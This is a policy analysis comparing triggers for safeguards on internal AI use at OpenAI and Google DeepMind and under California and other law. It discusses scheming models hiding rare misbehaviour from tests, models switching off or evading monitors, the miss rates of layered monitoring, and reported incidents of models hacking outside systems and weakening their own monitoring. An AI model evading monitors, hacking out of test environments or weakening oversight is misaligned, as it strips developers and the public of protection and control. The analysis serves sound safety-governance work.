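Alongside the threshold, OpenAI explains that a model that can get past isolated environments and monitoring software "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". Hacking skill therefore matters even for risks unrelated to cyberattacks. For example, if the company relies on monitoring software to catch models that undermine safety research, a model skilled at hacking might switch that software off, and the company would miss the damage to its research.

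Google DeepMind reasons similarly about research automation, which it calls a cross-cutting risk factor. Each company attached duties on internal use to the capability it thought would make other dangers worse, but they picked different capabilities.

OpenAI's description of self-improvement helps explain why it left misalignment safeguards out of that category. It made self-improvement a separate category because of the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". It put sabotage of safeguards in the Research Categories, which it is still studying and which have no thresholds. But a model can fall into both groups. If every researcher had an AI assistant that was a very good engineer, those assistants would work throughout the company's code and could plant faults in it without hacking anything.

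The gap may be small in practice, because a model that good at engineering would probably be good at hacking too. GPT-5.6 Sol reached High in cyber capability but not in self-improvement. If later models follow the same order, the misalignment safeguards will already be in place when a model becomes a strong research assistant. They might still be the wrong ones, since a safeguard that stops a model from breaking out of its environment won't necessarily catch a subtle error in an experiment.

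#### What counts as a safeguard

OpenAI lists five claims that it could make about a model that might be misaligned:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It has good values, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would catch it in time.
- It lacks the access it would need.

The company has to identify each plausible known route to severe harm and show that at least one of these claims addresses it. If a coding agent might switch off a monitor, for example, OpenAI could remove the agent's permission to edit the monitor. It could also have testers pretend to be a hostile agent and see whether anyone notices. Or it could argue that the model is well aligned, citing its behaviour in tests and the clean record of earlier models.

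Zach Stein-Perlman objects to that last kind of argument in his commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A scheming model could misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model does something catastrophic in one task out of 100,000 and the company tests it on 10,000 tasks. The tests have about a 90% chance of missing the behavior. If staff then give the model a million tasks a day, it will occur about ten times a day. The objection doesn't apply to taking away permissions, which works even if the model is scheming, provided that the model can't get them back.

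Stein-Perlman also complains that the framework doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. The company must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that would fit any level of danger.

#### Is hacking skill enough?

High cyber capability may not trigger the duty by itself. OpenAI's explanation refers to hacking skill combined with "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Stein-Perlman thinks the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models with both.

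Long-range autonomy could also widen the duty. OpenAI says it may require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has this ability and is High in any category, including self-improvement. But it lists this only as a "potential response", and Stein-Perlman questions whether or when the company will measure the ability. He concludes that only cyber capability clearly triggers misalignment safeguards, and he tentatively wishes self-improvement did too.

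That would be a sensible change, and it would probably add little work if models keep reaching the cyber level first. But it would still leave "large-scale" undefined in OpenAI's policy. A few engineers could use a High model to rewrite the monitoring software, and that wouldn't be large-scale use in any ordinary sense. The duty also covers deployment but not testing, so it didn't apply to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI had rated one of the models involved as High.

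#### The halt at Critical

If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule applies whether or not the company plans a release, so OpenAI would have to stop work on a model that could enable experts to create a new pathogen even if only employees could use it. The company also says its approach at this level will have to withstand malicious insiders. Google DeepMind has no comparable rule for its misuse thresholds.

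The weakness is that OpenAI had not written the Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, and Stein-Perlman thought the Critical threshold for cyber sounded extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the framework, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the cyber threshold. OpenAI was still working on the update at that point.

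On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't yet rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused internal activities involving the model that didn't meet its strengthened security requirements. By 18 August, according to OpenAI, some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, but a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

OpenAI could fairly reply that the new requirements were the missing standard, so it didn't need to stop everything. But a company that writes the standard after it has the model can choose one it is able to meet. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did that, because there is no earlier version to compare.

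### Evading oversight at Google DeepMind

A model reaches the stealth level when Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would evade basic oversight and undermine human control. The company then has to periodically assess the misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. The assessments can consider what the model can do, how inclined it is to misbehave, and how good the company's defences are. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

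The company must also approve high-risk internal deployments at this level before they begin, as it must at the research-automation levels. In other respects the duty is lighter:

| | Stealth level | Research-automation levels |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Significant | Severe |
| Approval of high-risk internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Alert threshold for early warning | No | Yes |
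| Aim to inform governments of an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | No | Yes |

This trigger fits covert sabotage well. A model needs some knowledge of who is monitoring it and how to avoid them to spoil a safety study without getting caught. If it lacks that knowledge, ordinary oversight will probably catch it fairly soon. The level should therefore come before the harm, unlike the research-acceleration level. The trigger fits less well when a model spoils a study through carelessness or because its training rewarded impressive results, since such a model may not try to hide what it did.

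The ability is hard to measure because a misaligned model that can evade oversight has an incentive to hide this during tests. The wording "cannot rule out" helps because it makes doubt a reason to act. But a strict reader could say that nobody can rule this out for any advanced model, while a lenient reader could wait for strong evidence. The framework doesn't define "basic" oversight, so the company largely decides what qualifies.

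Chain-of-thought monitoring, Google DeepMind's example of a safeguard, would do little against a model that can reliably evade it. OpenAI includes such models in the second of the three tiers of loss-of-control risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Google DeepMind can choose stronger safeguards, and its periodic assessments should show when it needs them. But it doesn't say how often it carries out these assessments, and an annual one would be nearly useless for a model updated every month.

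### Tools and general capability

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to require monitoring for reasons that had less and less to do with any particular dangerous skill.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI monitored |
|---|---|
| 7 August | All uses of Astra as an agent, including training and testing |
| 18 August | Also all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
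| October | All frontier reinforcement learning runs and tests, and internal use of Codex, its coding agent |
| 18 November | All internal deployments in which a model uses tools |

In a little over three months, OpenAI went from monitoring one model because it might be good at hacking to monitoring every internally deployed model that can use tools. A tool is anything that lets a model do more than write an answer, such as run code or open web pages.

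OpenAI had also learned in July that testing before deployment wasn't enough. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported failures during internal use of a long-running model that existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model, then restored limited access with monitoring that follows the model's whole sequence of actions.

#### How the monitoring works

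OpenAI's new system has several layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Small detectors run on every token and look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. If they find one, other models examine that model's reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents, which take more compute, review only the cases that reach them. They can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

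A company would filter sessions in stages because people couldn't read them all. Suppose staff run a million sessions a day and the detectors flag 1% of them, or 10,000. If the reviewing models pass on 2% of those, the investigators read 200 transcripts and perhaps send ten of them to people, few enough for a small team to look into.

The disadvantage is that misses add up. If each of the three layers catches 95% of the real problems that reach it, the whole system catches about 86%, because all three must flag a problem before anyone hears about it. A company could make the detectors more sensitive, but the later layers would then have more to process, and the system would cost more.

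OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than training it, so monitoring uses a smaller share of the company's total compute. If OpenAI monitored a third of its inference, the overhead would be about 7% of its total inference compute.

#### Easy to apply, easy to change

A company knows whether it has given a model tools, so it needs no forecast or historical baseline to apply this trigger. Deciding whether a model is as capable as Sol is somewhat harder. A small model might be better at hacking and worse at everything else, and OpenAI doesn't say which ability would count. The comparison will matter less over time, because ordinary models will probably pass Sol's level soon.

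The rule also covers the stage that Google DeepMind leaves out. It would have applied to the July hacking test, and it did apply to the September training run in which a model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's slow response to that alarm suggests that a duty to monitor should come with a duty to respond.

Some harm doesn't involve tools. An employee could ask a model for help with a pathogen and take notes, or a researcher could copy a flawed experimental design from a chat window. OpenAI may watch for such cases in other ways, but a trigger based on tools doesn't require it to.

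Monitoring may also get less reliable as models improve. The California complaint cites OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI announced these rules in blog posts while version 2 of its framework was still in force. This let it act within weeks, whereas a formal revision would probably have taken longer, but it could also drop the rules just as quickly. By contrast, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework before leadership decides on them.

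#### Safety cases and outside assessors

OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, apply to any frontier training run with reinforcement learning, even if no one has shown that the model can hack or do research. A developer that adopted both these guidelines for training and Google DeepMind's safety cases for deployment would have far fewer gaps.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether difficult tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI hopes to show that the models have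 not tried it. This may be hard to establish because its agents twice weakened their own monitoring in October.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Even with these limits, outsiders will examine internal use of models without waiting for a capability threshold. The programme is so far a voluntary pilot, and OpenAI is not obliged to repeat it.

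### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers based on the computing power they use to train a model and their revenue. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send a summary of any assessment of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

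The law sets a lower bar for harm than OpenAI's own framework. Under the definition OpenAI uses to comply with the law, a risk counts if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The 2025 framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 60 people would qualify under the first definition but probably not the second.

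OpenAI's older framework ties duties on internal use to a model's hacking skill. Its compliance document, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models getting round oversight, which is closer to Google DeepMind's stealth level. The document treats self-improvement as one way that people could lose control of a model, and it is the only part of the loss-of-control category that OpenAI doesn't call exploratory.

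New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also deal with internal use. Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to internal risk reports with all three in mind. The European code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research as a factor to consider when assessing a model's risks. But none of the three uses a research-automation threshold to trigger a duty on internal use.

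SB 53 can still make such a threshold binding indirectly, because it requires developers to follow their published frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework to making a safety case before staff use an automated researcher, it could violate the law by skipping that step.

This also shows how much SB 53 leaves to developers. The law is better at making companies keep and explain their promises than at making those promises strong. A company can satisfy much of it by describing modest practices and following them. The duty to send summaries to officials covers "any" assessment, so a company that does few assessments has little to send. The public doesn't receive the summaries, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest AI companies.

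#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests. He argues that this created a public nuisance (a danger to the public) and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also described the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

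Neither legal ground depends on a capability threshold or on the release of a model. The suit is about developing and testing models, which Google DeepMind's review leaves out. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. On that argument, a company's own capability rating could become evidence against it. When OpenAI rated Sol as High for cyber capability, it recorded that it knew what the model could do.

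He also claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If that claim succeeds, other companies might take more care to keep their promises. They might also make vaguer ones, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the disputed practices, the Associated Press reports. That could cost OpenAI far more than a penalty under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations during tests, which gives the first point some support. But OpenAI's reply doesn't address the allegation that it missed warnings before the attack.

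No court has ruled on these claims. Even a successful suit would come long after the harm and would give other developers only a rough idea of what they must do before their next test. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for duties that apply beforehand, though the threat of being sued may make companies take such duties more seriously.

### Comparing the triggers

In a hypothetical case, a large company subject to all of these rules starts training a model with tools in January. In March, the model's hacking ability reaches OpenAI's High level. In April, the company finds that it can't rule out that the model would evade basic oversight. In May, thousands of employees start using the model, some of them for high-risk work. By December, the company has confirmed that AI progress has sped up substantially.

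| Trigger | When the duty starts | How easy to measure | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research acceleration | December | Very hard, because it needs a baseline | Anything that happens before research speeds up | A safety case that can hold up the company's most valuable work |
| Hacking skill | Before wide use in May | Fairly easy, with good tests | Tests, small deployments and sabotage without hacking | Misalignment safeguards for every large deployment |
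| Evading oversight | Before high-risk use in May | Hard, because a model may hide the ability | Tests, and harm from obedient models | Repeated assessments |
| Access to tools | January | Easy | Harm through advice alone | About 20% of the inference monitored |
| Size of the developer | Already in force | Easy | Whatever the developer's framework leaves out | Writing reports and following the framework |

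The order could change, but in 2026 OpenAI monitored tool use, then rated models High and later Critical for cyber capability, roughly in that sequence. It did this without announcing that any model had reached High in self-improvement.

#### Why not use the earliest trigger for everything?

The easiest triggers to measure are also the least precise. A trigger based on tool use, for example, covers both a model that searches the staff handbook and one that edits its successor's training code. Monitoring both makes sense because it can run automatically and the overhead depends on how much the model does.

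A safety case is different because people have to write and judge it. Suppose a company has 400 internal applications that use models with tools, and each safety case takes two people three months to write. Covering every application would take 200 years of staff time, while covering only the ten riskiest would take five. These figures are invented, but they show why a duty that takes more staff time needs a narrower trigger.

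Hacking skill and the ability to evade oversight are narrower triggers than access to tools, and they would still cover many of the models that could do the most damage by acting against their developer. A company could require a safety case when a model has either ability and is about to get access to important systems. This rule would cover a dangerous coding agent well before research measurably sped up. It would take more work than Google DeepMind's current rule because more models would qualify, and the company would still have to decide which systems are important.

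#### The danger from speed

None of these alternatives is designed to measure how fast AI research is moving. A well-behaved model could help a company make three years of progress in one year without doing anything the monitors would flag.

If the company tested its models whenever their general capability rose by a set amount, it would know when to run the next test, but not whether it would have enough time to build safeguards after getting the results. To judge that, it would need at least a rough estimate of the pace of research.
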